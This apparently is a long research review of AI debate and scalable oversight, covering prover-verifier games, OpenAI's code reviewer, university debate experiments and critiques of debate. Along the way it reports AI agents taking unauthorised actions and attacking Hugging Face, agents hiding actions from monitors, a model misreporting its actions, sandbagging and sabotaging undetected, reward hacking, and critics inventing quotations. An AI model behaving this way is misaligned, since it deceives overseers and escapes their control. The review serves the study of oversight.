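The two provers never argue. The verifier sees one solution at a time, and nobody points out the mistake in a sneaky one. Training also needs an answer key, because the prover's reward depends on whether its answer is correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses this game as a baseline and gives the sneaky prover the correct answer so that it can avoid it. Debate needs no answer key, at least in principle. The 2024 researchers hoped that later versions of their game would need few known answers or none.

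The researchers found a tradeoff between how well a model performs and how easy its work is to check. The later study's title calls this the "legibility tax". A company still competing on its model's accuracy has to decide whether to give up some performance for clearer solutions.

### From research critic to code reviewer

In 2025 OpenAI turned the idea of a critic into a code reviewer that its engineers use every day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer, which was trained as part of Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT, which influenced the new reviewer but wasn't practical enough to deploy. Unlike CriticGPT, which saw a question and an answer, the new reviewer can look through a whole codebase and run the code.

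It checks every proposed change inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Engineers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so the researchers accepted that it would miss some bugs. They want each comment to be worth the reader's time:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, any comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 60% chance of being correct saves 18 minutes on average. One with a 20% chance loses 14 minutes on average, so the reviewer should not make it.

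The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex writes entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues also found that the reviewer could catch a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. This supports the assumption behind debate that finding a flaw is easier than producing good work. But when the reviewer had less time to think, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on code written by people. The test also included only bugs people had already confirmed, so it couldn't measure how well the reviewer finds bugs people would miss.

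The same underlying model writes the code and reviews it, as in many debate experiments. OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to get around its own reviews and hadn't found any when the post appeared. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) presented the reviewer as scalable oversight in practice. It is probably the most widely used tool to come out of OpenAI's early oversight research, but it advises human engineers, and no opponent argues against it.

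### What OpenAI relied on in 2026

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's most urgent problem was AI agents taking unauthorised actions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that was built for long tasks and failed in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests, improved its training and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. That July, OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI promised stronger monitoring, alignment and containment in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

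On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for building safety cases, organised around the same three measures. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI recommends removing flawed tasks from the training data, penalising models that exploit them, isolating the computers used for training, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor detects trouble. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft.

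Unlike UK AISI's debate safety case, OpenAI's guidelines assume that a model may misbehave during training and focus on catching and containing the misbehavior. The measures The Indian Express describes don't include debate, but one would suit debate training. OpenAI says that automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought, so that the model doesn't learn to hide things there. The judge in Google DeepMind's debate training already read only the visible arguments.

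In November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards.

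OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model didn't always tell users truthfully what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Debate is supposed to reward honesty, but OpenAI can often check a model's claims about its actions more simply by looking at a log. Debate would be more useful for claims that can't be checked this way, such as a claim that a research result is sound.

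### Less readable reasoning

The most detailed of these statements is OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. The overview mentions neither debate nor scalable oversight. OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" against misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model.

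OpenAI also reports in the overview that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. In an earlier study, listed in its research index, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and it took this as support for monitoring those chains. OpenAI stresses that most of the new evidence comes from tests in which it asked the model to hide something. The company concludes that it needs ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its reasoning.

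OpenAI's Astra model uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same network layers repeatedly so that the model can do more reasoning without writing it out. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several outside safety experts worried mostly that other companies would take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

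Neither OpenAI's overview nor Kokotajlo's proposal draws a conclusion about debate. Less readable reasoning could make debate more valuable as a substitute for monitoring, because a judge needs only the arguments and an opponent can challenge them. But it would not make debate easier to trust, because a model that can hide its intentions from a monitor might also find it easier to hide exploration hacking, the danger that most worried UK AISI's researchers.

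### What might not be public

OpenAI's job advertisements give some idea of where it puts its staff. *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* is for a team that works on code review and on monitoring Codex. Projects usually last three to six months and should directly improve future models. The advertisement lists scalable oversight among several kinds of useful experience but doesn't mention debate, whereas Anthropic's advertisements still do. A second advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, is for people interested in both readable reasoning and scalable oversight.

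OpenAI also has an alignment blog, which OpenAI's *Hello World* compares to a lab notebook for work too early or too narrow for a full paper. The blog would suit a small debate experiment. The code reviewer appeared there, but no debate experiment has been found.

This is fairly good evidence that debate isn't one of OpenAI's main public safety projects, but much weaker evidence about its private work. Trębacz and colleagues mention that when OpenAI trains models to write code, it uses separate automated checks that have extra information and are deliberately oversensitive. They don't say whether the checks involve one model criticising another. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training where a company would use debate, and the Astra overview credits part of the model's better alignment to changes in how OpenAI grades the model's work during that stage, but it doesn't describe those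 changes.

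## University and independent groups that test debate

Researchers at New York University (NYU) and University College London (UCL) produced the best-known evidence that debate can help a judge, most of it in 2023 and 2024. Since then, small groups have done most of the testing outside the large companies. Their results seem to contradict each other largely because the studies differed in what the judge could see, how capable the judge was and what the researchers compared debate with.

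### The New York and London experiments

In 2022 Alicia Parrish, Samuel Bowman and others tested debates of one or two turns about long stories. Kenton and colleagues note that these did not make human judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues then let the judge decide how long each debate lasted. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team, to argue and judge. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said the stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long. The two debaters together could quote at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round.

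The judge's score depended on both accuracy and speed:

score = log₂ p − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gave the correct answer 80% would gain from another round only if it raised that probability to about 83%. Without this penalty for extra rounds, a debate could have continued until the debaters had quoted the whole story.

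Debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points, even though the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. More skilful debaters should miss less, while more skilful consultants should obscure evidence more often, so Michael and colleagues expected debate's lead to grow as models improved.

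Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with AI debaters and stories from the same collection. To make a debater more persuasive without training it, they had it write up to 16 versions of an argument and used another model to choose the most convincing one. With their strongest debaters, judges who could not see the story had these accuracies:

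| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Human judges were again ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. AI judges gained more from debate, but still scored far below the 92.5% of a model that could read the story. The AI judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This was the clearest sign until then that persuasive skill can help the judge when the speaker has an opponent. However, the human results came from only 21 of the 30 judges, whom the researchers selected by testing how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts.

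The next step was to train the debaters. Anthropic had tried this in 2023 but did not clearly improve its judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Samuel Arnesen and colleagues at NYU, reported the first success. But the debaters still had to defend the wrong answer half the time, as Kenton and colleagues point out, so the experiment could show that training improved the judge's verdicts but not that it taught a model to choose better answers.

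This academic work had close links to industry from the start. Four of the ten people who wrote the 2024 paper with Khan worked at Anthropic, including Bowman, who now leads a safety research group there. Arnesen had moved to OpenAI by 2025 and helped build its code reviewer. Two of Khan's co-authors came from MATS, a mentoring programme for people new to AI safety research. MATS has since supported another debate project.

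### Who runs the experiments now

Palaestra Research, a small independent group, is one of the few organisations outside the large companies with several months of published work on debate. Elasky and colleagues thank Coefficient Giving for support and the AI company Thinking Machines for computing credits. They also built on Arnesen's code for running debates and took advice from Michael, so the NYU project is still useful even though some of its members have left.

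The first research published by Arcadia Alignment's scalable oversight team is on debate, and Arcadia plans a series. Lennie Wells and Joan Velja trained debaters during a MATS placement, working with Shi Feng and Jacob Pfau. Pfau, who co-wrote UK AISI's safety case, also appears to have mentored the Arcadia team, which would mean that two of the most active outside projects depend partly on the same adviser.

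Maria Victoria Carro of the Universities of Genoa and Buenos Aires led a study of debate with co-authors in Argentina, Spain, France and Italy. Researchers at Brown University tested whether rhetoric can mislead human judges, and two at Harvard trained models to play prover-estimator debate. Gabriel Recchia, who had warned about confirmation bias in oversight, co-authored Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

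These groups differ widely in how much priority they give debate. Palaestra and Arcadia's oversight team have made debate a main line of work. A single university paper is much weaker evidence of commitment, since its authors may move to another subject after publishing it.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps when the judge can see everything the debaters can. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. In debate, a second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

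They measured the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. For each of these two categories, they calculated

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and then took the average. For the "wrong answer" category, TP is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, FP the number of correct answers it rejects, and FN the number of wrong answers it accepts. Like the correlation coefficient in Google DeepMind's experiment, this measure exposes a judge that accepts everything. If 75 of 100 answers are correct, such a judge has an F1 of 0.86 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

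Debate helped three of the five pairs of models. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
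| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The smaller Qwen gain comes from a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues consider it the more reliable figure. Neither of the last two results differs significantly from zero.

Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the three successful pairs and failed for the other two. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough.

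In the successful cases, most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting many more correct ones. In training, accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one. A second consultant did not produce the same benefit on the programming problems, so extra computing alone does not explain the critic's contribution.

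Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message. Seeing the later exchange left the judge's verdict unchanged 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals might still be useful in training, where the chance to reply could change what the players learn.

The condition is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe the same pattern as a capability threshold, meaning that debate works once the judge is good enough. They argue that the judge's general ability doesn't explain the results, but the three successful pairs were also the most capable, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

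Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test whether the critic beats the judge before they rely on debate, but this test requires questions with known answers, which are scarce in the fields where people most need debate. They also did not train their critic to win, so it had little incentive to lie. On the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's arguments scored within three points of the critic itself. Judges who rely on a critic this heavily could make more mistakes if it learned to mislead them.

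### What critics learn when they are rewarded for winning

Wells and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Google DeepMind's debate training. One model proposed solutions to mathematics problems and also played the critic, while a smaller model judged. With the weaker of the two judges they tried, debate improved the proposer's answers more than training without a critic did. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the proposer at first and attacked only in its last message, when the proposer could no longer reply.

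The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the proposer kept improving. Even a proposer that usually loses can raise its chances of winning by giving a better answer. Whether a training run looks successful can therefore depend on whether one measures the proposer's answers or the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Wells's group limited the length of the model's reasoning because the problems were too easy for it. The results are also preliminary, since the main comparison used a single random seed.

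Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to study training. For each question, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model estimated the proposer's chance of being right at the end of every exchange. If J(a, c) is the judge's estimate after solution a and critique c, an ideal proposer wants the solution that survives its worst critique:

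maxₐ min꜀ J(a, c)

Training moves a model only part of the way towards this ideal, so the researchers imitated it with best-of-N selection. A player draws n options at random, with replacement, and uses the one that scores best. If there are N options, ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the chance of using the one with rank r is:

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the proposer uses its highest-scoring solution about 18% of the time, compared with 2% if it chose at random. The researchers changed n separately for each player, so they could see which player's improvement mattered.

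On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest made the proposer win more often but answer less accurately. Adding a critic prevented this reward hacking, and strengthening the critic through selection had no significant further effect. Rebuttals helped with programming and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs. Letting the proposer reason at greater length did worse than debate on the first two tasks but better on the proofs.

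Best-of-N selection avoids training, but the calls to Claude cost about $500 per question, or roughly $14,000 for the 28 questions in the main experiment. It also treats every question separately, so it can't show a critic learning a trick on one question and using it on the next, as could happen in training.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou went beyond simple critiques and tested prover-estimator debate, one of the more elaborate protocols that theorists have proposed. They used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks with long texts, in what they call the first end-to-end test of the protocol. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report that the incentives failed. Theorists had left open whether ordinary training would find the strategies in their proofs, and this result is an early sign that it may not.

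### Judges with beliefs and biases

The other university studies are mostly about the people who would judge debates. Judges in the hidden-story experiments had no opinion about the answer beforehand, whereas people judging a disputed scientific claim often would.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Some judges accepted the scientific consensus and others were sceptical of it. After filtering for quality, the researchers had 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Both groups judged more accurately after debates, which is encouraging, but the sceptical judges benefited less even though they had more to correct. Consultancy made judges who accepted the consensus more confident when they stayed wrong. Participants judged between six and nine sessions on average, so what they read in one could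 have affected their verdict in another.

Carro and colleagues avoided that problem by giving each person only one debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over a more specific claim, without any hidden text.

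The 507 human participants were spread across five conditions. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from a single debate condition, which had about 92 judges, based on the percentages. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. After the sessions, the debate group was about nine points ahead, which is a fairer measure of debate's advantage than the 16-point rise. Even with debate, the judges' accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

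Combining several judges' verdicts helped more. With each judge's vote weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges confer afterwards did not improve accuracy further. This somewhat supports the theorists' suggestion of using juries, at least if the jurors vote independently.

AI judges were much less consistent. Carro's team told some of them to hold a true or false belief about the subject. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when it started with a true belief, but lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with a false belief. Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% without being told to hold any belief. Panels of AI judges didn't reliably fix this. Three copies of one model became less accurate when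 they had to reach a consensus, while panels of seven judges drawn from five different models became more accurate after discussion.

Rhetoric can still sway a judge who has no strong beliefs. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a bias, such as technical jargon, extra length or fallacious reasoning. This shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it accused the right suspect or the wrong one. No single style had a statistically significant effect.

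The title overstates what the experiment found. The study shows that human judges are vulnerable to manipulation, but Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so the average persuasive text might have less effect. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the study doesn't test debate's main defence, which is that the opponent can point out the jargon or the fallacy. On the other hand, the researchers wrote their manipulations by following a recipe, and a model trained to win might find more effective ones.

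### Why the results differ

The experiments agree most clearly when debaters can quote a text that the judge can't see. In that setting, NYU and UCL both found large gains over consultancy, and Google DeepMind's 2024 experiments also found gains. When the judge can see everything, the benefit depends much more on the judge. Palaestra's stronger models made good use of a critic, while its weaker ones stopped checking the answers themselves. Carro's weakest AI judges also did worst. This suggests that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to use a debate, although nobody has established what that level is.

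The gains differ in size partly because of the baseline. Consultants in Khan's study had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so Palaestra's gains of 7 to 16 points are more impressive than the same gains would be in that study. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, however, because Palaestra measured macro-F1 instead of accuracy.

There is a more serious disagreement over whether stronger debaters help. Khan and colleagues found that they did. But Elasky and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and others that measured oversight across capability gaps in four games. Of the four, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success declined in every game as the supervised system became stronger. The two findings are compatible because Khan's main AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was also the strongest debater. The judge could not read the story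 but was otherwise as capable as the models it supervised. Khan's study is therefore good evidence about judges who lack information but weak evidence about judges who are less intelligent than the debaters.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia found that a prompted critic was enough, but in Google DeepMind's early tests, a critic that didn't train alongside the generator brought little or no benefit. Arcadia's questions may have been too easy, or its selection too mild, for the proposer to learn to beat a fixed critic. In a long training run, the proposer has many more chances to find the critic's weaknesses. Arcadia plans to compare its method with full training runs, which should help settle the question.

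Rebuttals seem to matter mainly when the first critique leaves the judge unsure. They made no difference in Palaestra's experiments, where judges either accepted the first criticism or failed to use it. They helped in DeepMind's training only after the researchers weakened the judge. Arcadia's formal proofs are an exception, where rebuttals made the results worse.

The human studies are mostly consistent. People can learn from a debate on average and still be vulnerable to a debater who writes in a misleading style. Researchers prompted the models in those studies to argue, while the recent training experiments used AI judges. None of these groups has yet trained debaters to win over human judges, where the weaknesses Liu and colleagues found would matter most.

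## Reasons given for ranking debate lower, and the replies

Several people who once tested debate now work on something else, but this doesn't show that they have lost faith in it. Beth Barnes ran OpenAI's debates between people. *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024) introduces her as head of research at METR, which measures what AI models can do. Since his 2024 study of persuasive debaters, Khan has posted work on hidden objectives in models and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. The stated reasons for ranking debate lower come from both critics and people who have worked on debate.

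### Short timelines

Debate still needs better theory, better judges and its own training set-up, so it may not be ready in time if systems far more capable than people arrive within a few years. AI control can start with the models companies already run. Rohin Shah said in December 2025 that his group at Google DeepMind knows what it needs to do and that the hard part is putting it into practice.

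Yet Shah's preference for practical work doesn't rest on short timelines. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Shah expects years to pass between the first automated AI researchers and a full intelligence explosion. His median estimate is that chain-of-thought monitoring will keep working for another four or five years. He thinks alignment researchers can look at what is going wrong now, forecast the next year or so and fix the problems with fairly normal machine learning. He expects AI to speed up alignment research about as much as capabilities research, so he would rather do what is possible today and adapt later. He was talking about alignment in general, but the same reasoning would justify leaving the hardest parts of debate until later.

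Geoffrey Irving has shorter timelines and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In his June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he defended an estimate that superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years, though he hopes it takes ten or twenty. He wants to pursue several long-range ideas at once, including scalable oversight, because he doesn't trust evidence from today's models to hold for much stronger ones.

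Irving traces this disagreement back to OpenAI. He recalls that in 2018 or 2019 Dario Amodei, his co-author on the debate paper, expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. Irving was less hopeful, and remained so after his later work at DeepMind. Around 2022 his team there trained a chatbot called Sparrow that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. When the team then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Anyone who expects good behaviour to persist as models grow would see less need for debate. This is only Irving's account of Amodei's view, though, and Amodei may have changed his mind.

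The best reply to the argument from short timelines is that if hundreds of people already do the urgent safety work, one more researcher may achieve more elsewhere. Resolution's founders think safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", and that researchers who join a company find it hard to resist "the draw towards urgent pre-ASI safety work" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). But they admit that no theory-focused non-profit has yet changed how companies train their largest models, and they call the challenge of doing so in two or three years immense. They hope to make up the time by automating research, since a computer can check a proof more easily than it can check an experiment's design.

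Speed is another obstacle. Irving thinks the training methods that turn out to be safe may be two to ten times slower than the alternatives, and that companies might use them only if governments helped slow the race. He didn't name debate, but it would plausibly be one of these methods.

The incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, strengthen the case for urgent work inside companies. Google DeepMind's debate training slightly weakens the case for ranking debate lower, because it showed that debate can run on a company's own models, which puts the method closer to practical use than it was in 2024. On balance, short timelines are a good reason for a company to put most of its safety staff on other work, but a much weaker reason for a university theorist to stop working on debate.

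### Models that already deceive their overseers

Fabien Roger argued in a 2024 post, *Open consultancy*, that debate improves the reward, but a better reward helps only if the model tries to earn it. The post lists conditions under which debate would fail. If a few actions are enough to cause a catastrophe, the debater that should expose a dangerous plan could argue badly on purpose. Training would eventually correct this, but perhaps too late. Debate could also fail through exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying behavior that training would reinforce, because giving a model an opponent doesn't make it try to win. The last condition is that models become so persuasive that they can argue equally well for right and wrong answers.

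Julian Michael, who helped run New York University's debate experiments, raised a broader objection in his late 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He doesn't accept the argument that a truthful model would be enough for alignment because one could ask it what the right thing to do is. An overseer can check whether a model followed an instruction, but the person who gave the instruction may have meant something else. That person may also want something they would reject after thinking about it properly, and nobody can collect feedback from a wiser version of themselves.

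Michael proposed studying this with an experiment he calls specification sandwiching. Someone starts with only a naive idea of what they want. An AI system helps them work it out and write better instructions, and they then judge whether the new instructions are an improvement. He admitted that a manipulative system could produce the same approval. Debate might help expose the manipulation, but it wouldn't establish what counts as manipulation.

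Debate's defenders accept much of this criticism. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues applies only where single errors do little harm, and only if researchers find exploration guarantees. A member of the same UK AISI team thought it important that some of the resulting ideas don't depend on debate. In the 2025 talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, the speaker suggested that one could replace debate with another oversight method and still find the same sub-problems. A commenter on UK AISI's agenda, who didn't expect debate to work, agreed that the sub-problems were worth solving.

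Bad rewards are also linked to bad motives. Irving said in his interview that models Anthropic had trained on tasks where they could cheat became somewhat malicious in other ways. UK AISI got a similar result with openly available models. If faulty rewards help create deceptive models, better rewards should prevent some of them. Irving also pointed out that companies have tried very hard to remove reward hacking, but the models they release still do it.

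This evidence weakens the claim that the training signal is the wrong thing to focus on, but it doesn't address the case of a model that is already hiding its goals. OpenAI's finding that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor makes that case more worrying. Researchers could test whether debate helps with such models by training models to withhold arguments, then checking whether an opponent or continued training gets the models to reveal them. Most debate experiments published so far have been of a different kind.

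### Judges with predictable weaknesses

A model in training will find whatever its judge gets wrong. Irving compared this with Go, where a program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. As an amateur, he noticed that he too played worse after too many games against weak players. A judge who never improves is like the fixed opponent, and people can't be retrained every time a model learns a new trick.

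Michael's experience with AI judges was also discouraging. The judge in Khan's study accepted a lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time, which made it far too easy to exploit. Michael and his colleagues later trained a better-calibrated judge, and stronger debaters still made its verdicts more accurate. But he concluded that models weren't very good at judging or debating. He expected debate to need as much investment as companies put into RLHF, including a lot of human feedback, before it could compete. He also noted that it's unclear how to reward the debaters when both answers are wrong.

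Even an unbiased judge can fail, as happened in Barnes's physics debates when neither side could find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Irving wrote in a forum comment that later experiments were too small or too weak in other ways to detect this problem. Successful debates on short questions are therefore poor evidence that the problem has been solved.

Barnes herself suggested that obfuscated arguments, though easy to build in the example about prime factors, may be hard to build for many other questions, and that people may be able to tell which questions are which. Researchers could test this by trying to build an obfuscated argument against a standard test for prime numbers and seeing what gets in the way. If they could identify the risky questions in advance, they could use debate on the others.

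The general defence against a misleading debater is the opposing debater. When someone asked Michael whether training models to win would also train them to manipulate, he said that the opponent has to point out the manipulation. The judge could also reject arguments from a debater who breaks agreed rules. Irving gave the example of Robert Moses, a powerful New York official who wrote bills with clauses that gave him extra power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills, but an equally skilled opponent would have read them out before the vote.

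This defence needs opponents who are equally well informed. Irving has written that two copies of a model shouldn't be able to hide much from each other if each can see the other's context, but a stronger model could beat a weaker one with arguments that the weaker one can't answer. The judge's ability to check things may also help less than expected. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports the result in its title from a small experiment with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, which may have been too small for the result to mean much.

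The worry has grown since 2025. Google DeepMind's critic made the judge more reliable but also learned to invent quotations, and the human studies found that misleading styles sway people. However, every method that rewards a model for convincing somebody has this weakness, and in DeepMind's experiment plain AI feedback was worse. The evidence is therefore a reason to work on judges and deliberately look for obfuscated arguments, which is why Irving wants more experiments with people and new datasets.

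### One critique may be enough

Every extra turn in a debate uses computing power and gives the judge a longer transcript to read. In Palaestra's experiments, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. OpenAI's code reviewer is a single critic already used in practice, and according to Trębacz and colleagues, over 80% of developers' reactions to it have been positive. A company that already has such a critic needs a good reason to add an opponent to reply to it.

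One reason for ranking debate lower is that a critique can be wrong, and a weak judge may not notice. In Google DeepMind's training, letting the generator reply helped only when the judge was weak, which is the situation debate is designed for.

Irving attributes the weak results to today's models being unable to argue for long, a problem he doesn't expect superintelligent models to have. He may be right, but this explanation is a little too convenient, since it lets debate's supporters discount any negative result from current models. They would have a stronger case if they could say in advance how good a model must be before the later turns of a debate help.

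For now, the evidence supports using a single critique on tasks like code review. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking that their two conditions hold for each new type of task before using debate to assign rewards, but they don't conclude that people should stop studying debate. Much of the disagreement is about terminology, because the standard game in DeepMind's 2026 training consisted of one solution and one critique.

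### Checkable tasks and stronger AI judges

If companies' current progress continues, checkable tasks and good AI judges may cover most of what people want from AI, leaving little for debate to do. Companies have made rapid progress by training models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. For tasks without a clear answer, Irving believes that since OpenAI's o1, its first reasoning model, companies have also shown models' work to other models and used the verdicts as rewards. He said he doesn't know this for certain, because he hasn't worked at a company in that period. He also described how companies notice gaps in what their models can do and buy or generate data to fill them.

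This argument is right where a program can check the answer. Google DeepMind got its best result by training on the true answers, which beat debate. But stronger AI judges aren't really an alternative to debate, since a debate needs a judge too. In a 2024 forum discussion of the paper by Kenton and colleagues, one defender of debate thought it could plausibly scale to superintelligence if people eventually handed the judge's role to powerful AI systems. The defender usually thought of debate as a way to reach the point where AI can take over from human researchers, leaving later systems to later work.

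A better judge also has to keep improving as the model improves. Irving expects rewards based on self-critique to work for somewhat fuzzier tasks and then break down. DeepMind's plain AI feedback broke down even on mathematics problems, with a judge that started out slightly more accurate than the model it graded.

The hardest cases are probably those where people have no reliable test. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of conceptual alignment research, which humans evaluate mainly by thinking about it, a method he considers comparatively weak. He also thinks that AI systems able to do the experimental parts of alignment research could help a great deal by testing and improving scalable oversight. On that view, AI systems would work on checkable tasks first, and that work would then improve debate.

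How much room verifiable training leaves for debate depends on how quickly models improve at tasks nobody can check automatically. Irving said he wished a website tracked this rate, but he didn't know of one that did. The growth of verifiable training has made debates about school mathematics less important as an end in themselves, but not debates about research plans or policy. Very few experiments have tested debate on those topics, so researchers should shift their tests toward them.

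### Whether consultancy was a fair comparison

Much of the early evidence for debate, including Khan and colleagues' results, comes from comparisons with consultants who had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Roger argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should check that debate beats a stronger baseline.

In his alternative, the AI system chooses which answer to defend. The developer trains it to be as convincing as possible and then uses the answer it picks. Let c be how convincing the best argument for the correct answer is, and w the same for the wrong answer. A model that knows both values will choose the correct answer whenever

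c > w

This holds even if the model is scheming, provided it pursues the reward. In ordinary consultancy, the judge sees only one argument, so they must also know how convincing a correct argument should sound.

Roger thought open consultancy could also sometimes beat debate. This could happen when the correct answer is only slightly easier to argue for and the judge's reactions are very noisy. For example, if convincingness averages 52 points for the correct side and 50 for the wrong side, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 20, the correct side wins a debate only about 53% of the time. An open consultant who knows the averages always picks the correct side, because that gives it a better chance of convincing the judge.

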